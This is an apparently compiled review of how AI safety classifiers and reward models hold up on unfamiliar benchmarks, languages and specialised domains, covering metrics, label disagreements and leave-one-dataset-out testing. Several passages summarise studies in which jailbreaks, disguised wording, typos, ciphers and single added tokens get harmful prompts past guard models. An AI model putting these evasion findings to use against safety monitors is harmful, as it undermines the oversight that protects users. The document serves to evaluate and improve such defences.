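# How well safety classifiers and reward models generalise across benchmarks and specialised domains

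## What are safety classifiers and reward models, and what counts as generalisation?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Developers use one to catch messages that an AI assistant should not receive or send, and often call it a guard model or guardrail. A reward model scores or compares answers by quality, standing in for human judgement when developers train a language model or choose among its outputs.

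Developers train most safety classifiers and reward models on general data, then use them in other settings, such as a newer benchmark, a hospital's patient chat or a law firm's research tool. Generalisation is how well the models maintain their accuracy in those settings. They may not maintain it, because they learn from examples that people labelled, and the labels reflect those people's rules and the limits of their knowledge.

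### Safety classifiers

The text a classifier receives depends on what it is checking. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, has one prompt for checking the user's message and another for checking the assistant's reply. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first check must leave out the reply, while the second must include the user's message as context. A reply such as "yes, twice a day is fine" can't be judged without the question. Llama Guard 4 outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories.

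Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which documents an earlier version, explains how to get a score as well as a word from the model. The probability that the model assigns to its first output token (a word or piece of a word) serves as the score for "unsafe", and developers compare it with a threshold. OpenAI offers a hosted classifier that returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, for both the assistant's input and its output. OpenAI advises developers to use these scores as signals for their own policies rather than to block content automatically, since even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. It also warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model. A threshold can therefore become outdated even if the developer's users and topics stay the same.

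A written policy defines what counts as unsafe, and its taxonomy is the list of risk categories and their definitions. A fixed-taxonomy classifier learns one taxonomy from labelled examples during training and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, "never actually sees the safety policy" behind the labels. A policy-conditioned classifier takes the written policy as a second input when it is used and should apply whatever rules the policy contains.

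The line between fixed and editable taxonomies is a little blurred. Llama Guard's prompt contains its category list, which Meta lets developers edit, yet OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) counts Llama Guard among the "prebaked" models with fixed taxonomies. Taxonomies also differ a good deal in size. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 open classifiers, including Google's ShieldGemma with 4 categories, Llama Guard with 14 and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety with 23.

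### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a medical assistant receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe under its policy, and a classifier sorts them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe, and flags 80 of the unsafe items and 45 of the safe ones. Recall, the share of unsafe items flagged, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of safe items flagged, is 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 of 125, or 64%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. Accuracy is 93.5%, which looks better than it is because a classifier that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

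All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall but usually reduces precision. Harsh and colleagues show this with Qwen3Guard, an open classifier from Alibaba that has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. When they counted controversial items as safe, its recall was 46.8% and its precision 89.1%. Counting them as unsafe raised recall to 84.0%, lowered precision to 68.8%, and moved the model from tenth place to first in their ranking. They rank by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. That seems right for a filter on suicide content, but less obviously so for a legal help line, where every false positive denies somebody an answer.

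AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But AUC can hide a practical failure. If every score is 0.3 lower on a new dataset, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but the old threshold may miss most of the unsafe items it would otherwise have caught.

F1 has a different problem for comparisons across benchmarks, because it changes with the share of unsafe items. On a benchmark where half the items are unsafe, the classifier above, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, has a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. On live traffic where 1% of messages are unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of 14% and an F1 of 0.24. This drop looks like a failure to generalise, but the classifier is just as good at telling safe from unsafe.

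### Reward models

A reward model usually learns from pairs. A person, or another language model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern form from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

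P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair, this means making the following loss small:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores two answers to a tenant's question about withholding rent, giving A 2.0 and B 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model's probability that A is the better answer is sigmoid(1.5), or about 82%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores little. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order, with a gradient about four and a half times as large as when the labeller chose A.

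The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. The constant could even differ between prompts without affecting the loss, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. A score of 3.1 for a legal answer therefore means nothing by itself, and a developer cannot simply set a pass mark on such scores as they would with a safety classifier.

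The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that the labels prefer. Chance is 50%, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half correct. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for the scores: choosing training data, giving the feedback signal in reinforcement learning, and ranking outputs at the time of use. The simplest form of ranking is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

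Zhong and colleagues sort reward models into three types by how the score comes about:

- A discriminative reward model is a language model with a small added layer, the scoring head, that turns its internal representation of the answer into one number. This is the most common design.
- A generative reward model writes its judgement in text. Those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) produce a critique first and a score after it. A shorter route, which *GRAM* (2025) describes, is to show the model two answers and take the probability of the label "A" as the score.
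- An implicit reward model has no scoring head and writes no verdict; its score comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of the answer.

Razin and colleagues note that a discriminative and an implicit reward model generalise differently even when they share the same base model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score.

### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. The term is too broad to be useful unless it is divided into types. Four types occur when people use general models in specialised fields, and they require different fixes.

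**New wording or topics.** A classifier trained on questions about street drugs may be given a patient's question about how to "come off my benzos". The rules are the same and any competent labeller could apply them, but the training data did not include this language. A model's robustness to new wording can also differ from its robustness to new topics. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on paraphrased and translated versions of its answers, as well as on mathematics and code. The implicit models were less robust than the discriminative ones to paraphrases and translations, but did as well or better on mathematics and code.

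A classifier faces a **new format** when, for example, it was built on single questions but has to judge a forty-turn consultation or the log of an agent that drafts and files a court form. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes a rough test of this. Qwen3Guard's developers took prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, had reasoning models respond to them, and labelled the reasoning traces and answers by hand. The open classifier WildGuard had an F1 of 84.4 on ordinary BeaverTails responses and 71.4 on the reasoning models' output. Llama Guard 4 fell from 68.6 to 59.3, but the older Llama Guard 3 rose from 67.9 to 72.0. Different models wrote the two sets of responses, so format is not the only thing that changed, and the figures show at most that a new format hurts some classifiers and not others.

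**New expert knowledge.** Everybody agrees that harmful medical advice is unsafe, but recognising it can require knowledge of pharmacology. For example, "You can take ibuprofen for your back while you are on warfarin" is calm and fluent but dangerous, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. An annotator who doesn't know about this interaction will mislabel the sentence as readily as a model will, and collecting more labels from the same annotators will only repeat the error.

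One kind of generalisation is to **a new definition of "unsafe" or "good"**. Meta's policy makes the sentence "An adult can take 400 mg of ibuprofen up to three times a day, with food" unsafe, because Llama Guard's category S6 bars any content with "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, none of which covers medical advice, so the same sentence is safe under OpenAI's policy. A pharmacy's own assistant is meant to give this kind of answer.

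This last shift differs from the others because the correct label depends on the policy. With unfamiliar wording, an odd format or a hard pharmacological fact, one label is correct and a better model could find it. When two policies disagree about a sentence, a fixed labeller, human or machine, that sees only the text must give it the same label every time, so it is wrong under one of them. If the policies disagree on 30% of messages, the labeller's error rates under the two policies add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or more, regardless of how much data or computing power is used.

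Qwen3Guard's results seem to show this effect. Its "strict" setting treats controversial items as unsafe, and its "loose" setting treats them as safe. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of user messages to a chatbot, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 when strict and 82.8 when loose. On Aegis, another safety benchmark, it does better when strict, with 91.4 against 76.0 when loose. The developers attribute the reversal to the benchmarks' different policies, with ToxicChat's being more permissive. This is plausible, though different shares of unsafe items could also explain some of the reversal, since F1 is sensitive to them. The developers also observe that benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. They suspect that some benchmark builders let borderline prompts through and trust the assistant to respond safely, while others prefer to block those prompts.

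The report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0, uses whichever setting scores higher on each benchmark. With either setting fixed across all seven benchmarks, the average is about 86. The four-point difference comes from knowing in advance which definition each benchmark uses, and a clinic with no labelled data of its own would not know this.

One solution is to include the definition of unsafe content in the classifier's input. The classifier in *RSafe* (2025) takes the active policy and the text and returns a rationale and a verdict, so the same sentence can get different labels under different policies without contradiction. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default taxonomy of more than 80 risk types, which the user can narrow, widen or replace with rules for a particular domain. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released a separate set of policies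 for teenage users, which its existing gpt-oss-safeguard classifier can apply. Whether such models actually follow the policy they receive has to be tested.

Reward models face the same problem with the meaning of "good". Suppose clinicians at one hospital prefer answers that name a dose, and clinicians at another prefer answers that send the patient to a doctor. Given pairs with one answer of each kind, a reward model that has perfectly learned the first hospital's preferences will do worse than chance at predicting the second's. Pooling the labels does not help. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability that an answer is preferred equals the share of labellers who preferred it. If the labels are split evenly between the hospitals, training therefore pushes the model to score both answers equally, even though the clinicians at each hospital have a firm preference.

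## Do safety classifiers keep their scores on benchmarks they were not built for?

Safety classifiers usually lose accuracy on a benchmark from a different source than their training data. The loss ranges from a few points to more than fifty, and part of it often comes from the benchmark's labels rather than the classifier.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) presents LR-Guard, a classifier built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model, and includes an experiment that isolates the effect of training data. LR-Guard's developers trained three versions, each on a different public dataset, and ran every version on all three test sets. The figures are F1 scores on prompts, averaged over three training runs.

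| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Every version in a column is tested on the same items, so the share of unsafe items can't explain the differences. In every column, the version trained on the matching dataset scores highest, by about 6 to 15 points. Leave-one-dataset-out testing extends this comparison by training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out.

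Released classifiers are harder to compare, because they differ in base model, training data and taxonomy all at once.

### A 57-point drop on unseen prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections: 700 jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules), 100 plainly harmful requests and 500 harmless messages. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, 135 of them harmful and 10 harmless. Many of the 135 present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research.

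Qwen3Guard 8B had the best accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy fell least for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause, meaning the classifiers' training data included the published prompts or close copies.

Part of the drop may come from a change in the mix of prompts. Harmless messages make up 38% of the published prompts and 7% of the new ones, so the accuracy of a classifier that flagged nothing would fall from 38% to 7%. Young's totals are detailed enough to work out recall on the harmful prompts alone, to within a few points. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten new harmless prompts.

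| Classifier | Accuracy, published → new | Recall, published → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% → 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% → 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is almost unchanged after this correction. Llama Guard's 26-point drop disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 also kept its recall, but at only about 50%, and it wrongly flagged a third of the harmless prompts. Young argues that generalisation should be the primary measure of a classifier, ahead of overall accuracy. On these figures, following that rule would mean choosing a classifier whose accuracy was low to begin with.

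Contamination is a weak explanation for the drop that remains. It can raise scores on published prompts, but it can't make new prompts hard, and these were hard for every classifier. None caught more than a quarter of the 28 prompts that Young framed as corporate business. Some of those prompts barely look harmful. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, which could be the start of a fraud or a legitimate request. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but annotators using a different written policy might well have called this prompt safe.

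The classifiers' taxonomies also affect their scores. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreak attempts, and most of the published harmful prompts are jailbreaks, so it can classify them correctly by recognising the jailbreak form. Llama Guard has categories only for kinds of harmful content, not for jailbreaks. The new prompts mostly lack both this form and explicit vocabulary that would reveal the harm. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, its developers generated some training prompts around keywords, such as the names of explosives, but also added harmless prompts with similar wording to discourage keyword matching.

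Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts in the same style as the published ones. If scores fell on those too, contamination would be the more likely cause, and if they held, the study's new prompts were harder or labelled differently. For now, a difference in difficulty or labelling seems more probable, though some contamination may contribute too. Fresh test items can also come from live use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes test sets for six new threats, drawn mainly from a production system's traffic and kept separate from the training data.

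### One classifier's rank on four datasets

Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 open classifiers shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of datasets. They pooled 79,331 items from four public sources. HarmBench and StrongREJECT consist of requests that an assistant should refuse, and people labelled the items in BeaverTails. RealToxicityPrompts contains naturally occurring text, which the Perspective API, an automated scorer, rated for toxicity. The table gives recall for five of the 14 classifiers.

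| Classifier | Overall rank | All items | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1 | 84% | 100% | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 2 | 77% | 99% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| WildGuard 7B | 3 | 74% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 93% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12 | 33% | 92% | 93% | 22% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 13 | 25% | 81% | 83% | 20% | 36% |

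MD-Judge, Granite Guardian, DynaGuard and DuoGuard ranked fourth to seventh, with recall between 71% and 64%. MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech detector, ranked last at 16%.

Qwen3Guard is first or joint first on three datasets but eleventh on StrongREJECT, where it missed 70 of 154 requests. Five other classifiers caught all 154, and even gpt-oss-safeguard, second from last overall, caught 83%. Harsh and colleagues attribute Qwen3Guard's uneven results to "dataset-specific biases", which mostly restates the finding.

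The overall ranking mostly reflects performance on RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies 85% of the items and all of the safe ones. The 75% of unsafe content that gpt-oss-safeguard misses is therefore mostly text that Perspective rates as toxic. If the four datasets count equally, Nemotron Safety ranks first and Qwen3Guard sixth. A developer who mainly wants to stop requests for dangerous help would care more about HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which together contribute only 257 items.

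Recall also varies by category. Averaged over the 14 classifiers, it is 78% for suicide and self-harm, 71% for violence and 43% for threats. EthicalEye, a small toxicity model, caught 92% of profanity and 19% of violence, while Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of profanity and 81% of violence. Harsh and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard relies on keywords and so misses implicit harm. A simpler explanation for its low recall on profanity is that Meta's taxonomy has no category for profanity, so a classifier following it should let swearing through. Health misinformation, the category closest to a specialised field, has only 591 items, too few for a hospital to learn much from the results.

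Recall was not significantly correlated with the logarithm of model size across the 14 models in this comparison (correlation 0.21, p = 0.48). But these models also differ in training data and policy, so the result doesn't show whether a larger version of the same classifier would do better. Comparisons within a model family are more informative, but their results are mixed. Qwen3Guard's average F1 on English prompts rises from 88.1 for the 0.6B version to 90.0 for the 8B, using the better setting for each benchmark. Young found the reverse for Llama Guard 3, with 59.9% accuracy for the 1B version and 48.4% for the 8B. The 1B version did better overall because it flagged more prompts and most of the test prompts were harmful, but it was right on only 64% of harmless prompts, against 97% for the 8B.

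### When only the labels change

Harsh and colleagues counted an item from RealToxicityPrompts as unsafe if its Perspective score was above 0.5. As a check, they moved this cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7, which changed the definition of "unsafe" but not the texts or the classifiers' verdicts.

| Cut-off for "unsafe" | Share of all items unsafe | Qwen3Guard recall | Qwen3Guard precision | Qwen3Guard F1 |
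|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 71% | 97% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 84% | 69% | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 92% | 34% | 0.49 |

Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 of the 14 classifiers at a cut-off of 0.3, but at 0.7 it ranks tenth, behind Llama Guard 4. The order of the leading models by recall is stable, as Harsh and colleagues emphasise, but recall is unaffected when a classifier flags text that the stricter definition of "unsafe" treats as safe. These two cut-offs are extreme, but they show that changing the definition can move a score by 30 points without any change in the classifier's behaviour.

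Public benchmarks differ in what they label and in their share of unsafe items, as well as in their cut-offs. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) finds that some label the prompt alone, others label a question with its answer, and some are built to measure whether an attack worked rather than whether a text breaks a policy. About 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, compared with 44% unsafe prompts in XSTest, which tests for false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest.

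Two classifiers often change rank from one benchmark to another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows WildGuard beating Google's ShieldGemma 9B on Aegis by 89.4 to 70.3 but losing to it on OpenAI's moderation dataset by 72.1 to 82.1. Differences in difficulty or in the share of unsafe items can't explain this change, because both classifiers judge the same items on each benchmark. WildGuard's notion of harm fits Aegis well but is too strict for OpenAI's labels. Training data similar to a benchmark's could also contribute to a good fit, and published scores don't separate the two effects.

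One way to handle datasets that define "unsafe" differently is to relabel them under a single taxonomy. For GuardZoo, which *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces, several language models and human adjudicators relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets using the same 15 categories. A more common approach, which *UniGuard* (2026) follows, takes less work and maps each classifier's own labels onto "safe" and "unsafe". Relabelling makes the comparison between classifiers fairer, but the new taxonomy, like the original definitions, may not match what a bank or a clinic considers unsafe.

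Rankings of language models by safety show the same instability. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares such rankings across combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The highest- and lowest-ranked models mostly kept their places, but the three least stable models were all fine-tuned for a specialised domain. One finance model moved across nine rank positions, and a medical model, Meditron3, moved across six.

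### Do newer classifiers do better?

Astroware AI released HaloGuard in July 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9 on the seven English prompt benchmarks from Qwen3Guard's report. Qwen3Guard 8B averages 86.2 in the same table, but that figure covers only its strict setting. Qwen3Guard's headline average is 90.0, less than a point below HaloGuard's. HaloGuard's scores are much more even, with a low of 83.5 on ToxicChat, while Qwen3Guard's strict setting drops to 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

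It is unclear how far this counts as generalisation, because HaloGuard's developers used some benchmark material to build the training data, both as a model for style and as a source of difficult harmless examples. They also measured performance on the English benchmarks at every major training iteration. They describe safeguards against test items leaking into training, but repeatedly checking a classifier against seven benchmarks during development still tends to fit it to them.

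The developers also reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's errors and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them. The share was 77% among apparent misses but only 3% among false alarms. Correcting the labels raised the small version's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953. The prompts they relabelled as safe include requests for a joke about men and for a plan for world domination, which few people would want blocked. But the reviewers judged every case by HaloGuard's own policy, so a label they counted as wrong could be careless or could be reasonable under a different policy.

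Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, checked labels by having two language models relabel 150 items from six benchmarks. The models applied each benchmark's own policy and did not see the original labels. Their agreement with the original labels was high, with Cohen's kappas of 0.89 and 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This suggests that most labels follow the benchmark's own definition. The result is consistent with HaloGuard's review, because bad labels are concentrated among the errors of a good classifier.

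Hu's main comparison avoids several of the problems above. It tests four dedicated safety classifiers and six general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The dedicated classifiers raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm outside the categories that their documentation covers. Whether those misses are failures depends on the classifier's purpose. For example, one benchmark tests whether models can identify immoral everyday actions, and missing those matters only to developers who want to catch them.

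An average over several balanced benchmarks can be fairly stable even when the individual scores vary widely. Hu found that leaving out any one of the seven benchmarks changed neither the ranking of the general-purpose models nor the broad comparison between them and the dedicated classifiers.

### The same meaning in different words

In the comparisons so far, the texts and the definitions of harm usually changed together. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) changed the wording of prompts but kept their harmful meaning, so the correct label stayed the same. It tested 15 classifiers on prompts with typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions, and on deliberate attacks. Simple changes of wording got past most of the classifiers. In one type of attack, adding a single token got prompts past them 44.5% of the time on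 average.

Differences in policy cannot explain these failures. Failures on enciphered text are a security concern, since ordinary users don't write in cipher, but typos and indirect language are common in real conversations. A patient who is ashamed of a drug habit, for example, may well describe it indirectly.

A classifier can perform consistently under different instructions and still lose accuracy on new prompts. Young gave five classifiers the same prompts under seven different sets of instructions. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by about one point. Young takes this as a sign that Qwen3Guard learned general safety concepts, but Qwen3Guard also lost the most accuracy on the new prompts.

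### Other languages

In November 2024, Bassani and Sanchez presented GuardBench, which was intended as a common standard for evaluating safety classifiers. It combines 40 datasets and includes prompts in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, but the datasets still define unsafe content differently. In 2026, Artificial Analysis, which ran its own comparison in partnership with Nvidia, still found no common standard for evaluating these classifiers.

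GuardBench's results in the four non-English languages are fairly encouraging for the strongest models. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B has an F1 of 90 on English prompts and 85 to 86 on the others. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the developers trained the Granite Guardian models on English data only and credit the multilingual ability of the underlying language model. MD-Judge's F1 drops much more, from 86 in English to between 66 and 72 in the other languages. It ranks sixth of 15 on English prompts and second from last on German ones.

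German, French, Italian and Spanish are close to English in script and well represented in most training data. Results are worse for languages less like these. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard's F1 is 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish and 17.3 in Arabic.

Training on many languages helps a classifier catch harmful prompts, but it can also make it flag more harmless ones. HaloGuard's training data covers 46 languages, and its small version misses only 5.8% of harmful prompts in the Indian-language group. However, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that this version also flags 68.5% of the harmless prompts in that group, compared with 4.3% in English. A hospital in India that tested it only on harmful messages would see excellent recall but wouldn't discover the false alarms until patients used it.

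## Why can a classifier with near-perfect test scores fail on a new dataset?

Developers usually test a classifier by setting aside a random share of their data and training on the rest. The test items are new to the classifier, but they come from the same sources as the training items. If each source has a distinctive format or style, a classifier can score well by recognising the source, and it may then do badly on data from other sources.

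In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect in classifiers that detect attacks on AI systems. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as an email so that an AI system reading it will follow them. The study covers 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. One has only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it with a similar dataset for most tests, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text and six contain both.

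As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Fomin ran every prompt through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on them. This simple kind of classifier, called a linear probe, learns one coefficient for each activation. To score a prompt, it multiplies each activation by its coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. It trains in minutes, so retraining it many times is practical.

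### Learning the source instead of the attack

Suppose a developer has two datasets, modelled on ones in Fomin's collection. Dataset A contains 1,000 attacks that try to extract a password from an assistant, all beginning with the same instruction to guard a secret password. Dataset B contains 1,000 ordinary office emails, all harmless.

The developer shuffles the 2,000 items, trains a classifier on 1,600 and tests it on the other 400. The table compares two rules that the classifier could learn. The figures for the second rule are invented.

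| Rule | Accuracy on the random test | Accuracy on new emails, half with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flag anything that begins with the password instruction | 100% | 50% |
| Flag anything that tries to override the assistant's instructions | 96% | 96% |

Training favours the password rule because it makes fewer errors, and the random test makes the rule look correct. But the rule flags none of the new emails, so its recall on them is zero. A larger random test would not reveal the problem, since the rule is right about every item in A and B.

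Recognising which dataset a prompt came from helps a classifier less when that dataset contains both attacks and harmless prompts. If 60% of dataset A's prompts were attacks, a classifier that could only tell that a prompt came from A would classify at most 60% of A's prompts correctly. It could still learn other cues, such as a template that the dataset's builders used only for attacks.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of datasets, each combining a set of harmful questions with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes used the activations of seven language models and were at least 98% accurate on random splits. On HarmBench, which was not in the training data, they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar collection of harmless instructions, largely because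 they labelled most unfamiliar text as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested what such probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the questions but keep their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to flag a style of question, because their training data contained few harmless questions in that style.

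Even a naive Bayes model, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on Wang and colleagues' random splits, with a range of 84% to 100%. A near-perfect score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises harm.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes the advantage of recognising the source:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
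2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been left out once, then pool the scores.

Datasets A and B alone are not enough for this, because leaving out A would leave no attacks to learn from.

Fomin compared this procedure with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

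The gap was 8.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 for Google's larger Gemma 3 27B. It was about twice as large for two small Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba, at 15.4 points for the 4B version and 16.5 for the 2B. All these probes had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, so the usual test did not show which would lose the most.

Results for individual datasets vary even more. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on six datasets, first after training with data from the same source and then after training without it.

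| Dataset | Share of attacks | Same source in training | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (office email) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
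| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The largest gap is on jayavibhav, where half the prompts are attacks, so knowing that a prompt comes from this dataset doesn't reveal its label. Some of the lost accuracy there must come from cues within the dataset or from its builders' definition of an attack. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does not distinguish shortcuts from differences in definition, and Fomin's collection combines several kinds of attack under one label.

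The type of attack poorly predicts how many attacks a probe will catch. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, where the attacks appear in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% using Llama's activations and none using Qwen 3.5 2B's.

The best threshold also varied across left-out datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. On BIPIA, a dataset of instructions planted in emails, code and tables, the default threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score 17 points below the best possible. Finding the best threshold requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which a developer may not have.

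Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 2026) ran a similar test with a different type of probe on 11 datasets covering general safety, regulation, finance, law and medicine. The mean AUC was 0.849 when the probe had examples from the dataset it was tested on and 0.728 when it had none. A classifier based on word frequencies also averaged 0.728 on left-out datasets. When the researchers left out all the safety datasets together, or all the compliance ones, the AUC fell to about chance.

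Some commercial developers already test their classifiers on datasets left out of training. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks that is tested this way at every release, leaving out each of 16 public benchmarks in turn. The detector's F1 was about 98.6% in ordinary cross-validation, but its score on one left-out benchmark was far below the average. Goehausen and Sousa attribute this to the benchmark's unusual role-playing structure.

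### Finding features that depend on one dataset

Single activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations into a much larger set of features. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a given token. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as role-play or chemical terms. A probe trained on these features has one coefficient for each, and a large positive coefficient means the feature pushes the score towards "attack".

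A feature's retention measures how much of its coefficient survives when a dataset is missing from the training data:

r = min over left-out datasets d of (coefficient without d / coefficient with all datasets).

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full probe, and retraining gives 1.8 without Enron, 2.1 without deepset and 0.3 without Mosscap. The ratios to the full coefficient are 0.90, 1.05 and 0.15, so r is 0.15 if no other dataset gives a lower ratio. The probe relied on this feature mainly because of Mosscap. A negative r would mean that the coefficient changed sign when a dataset was removed, so the feature became evidence against an attack.

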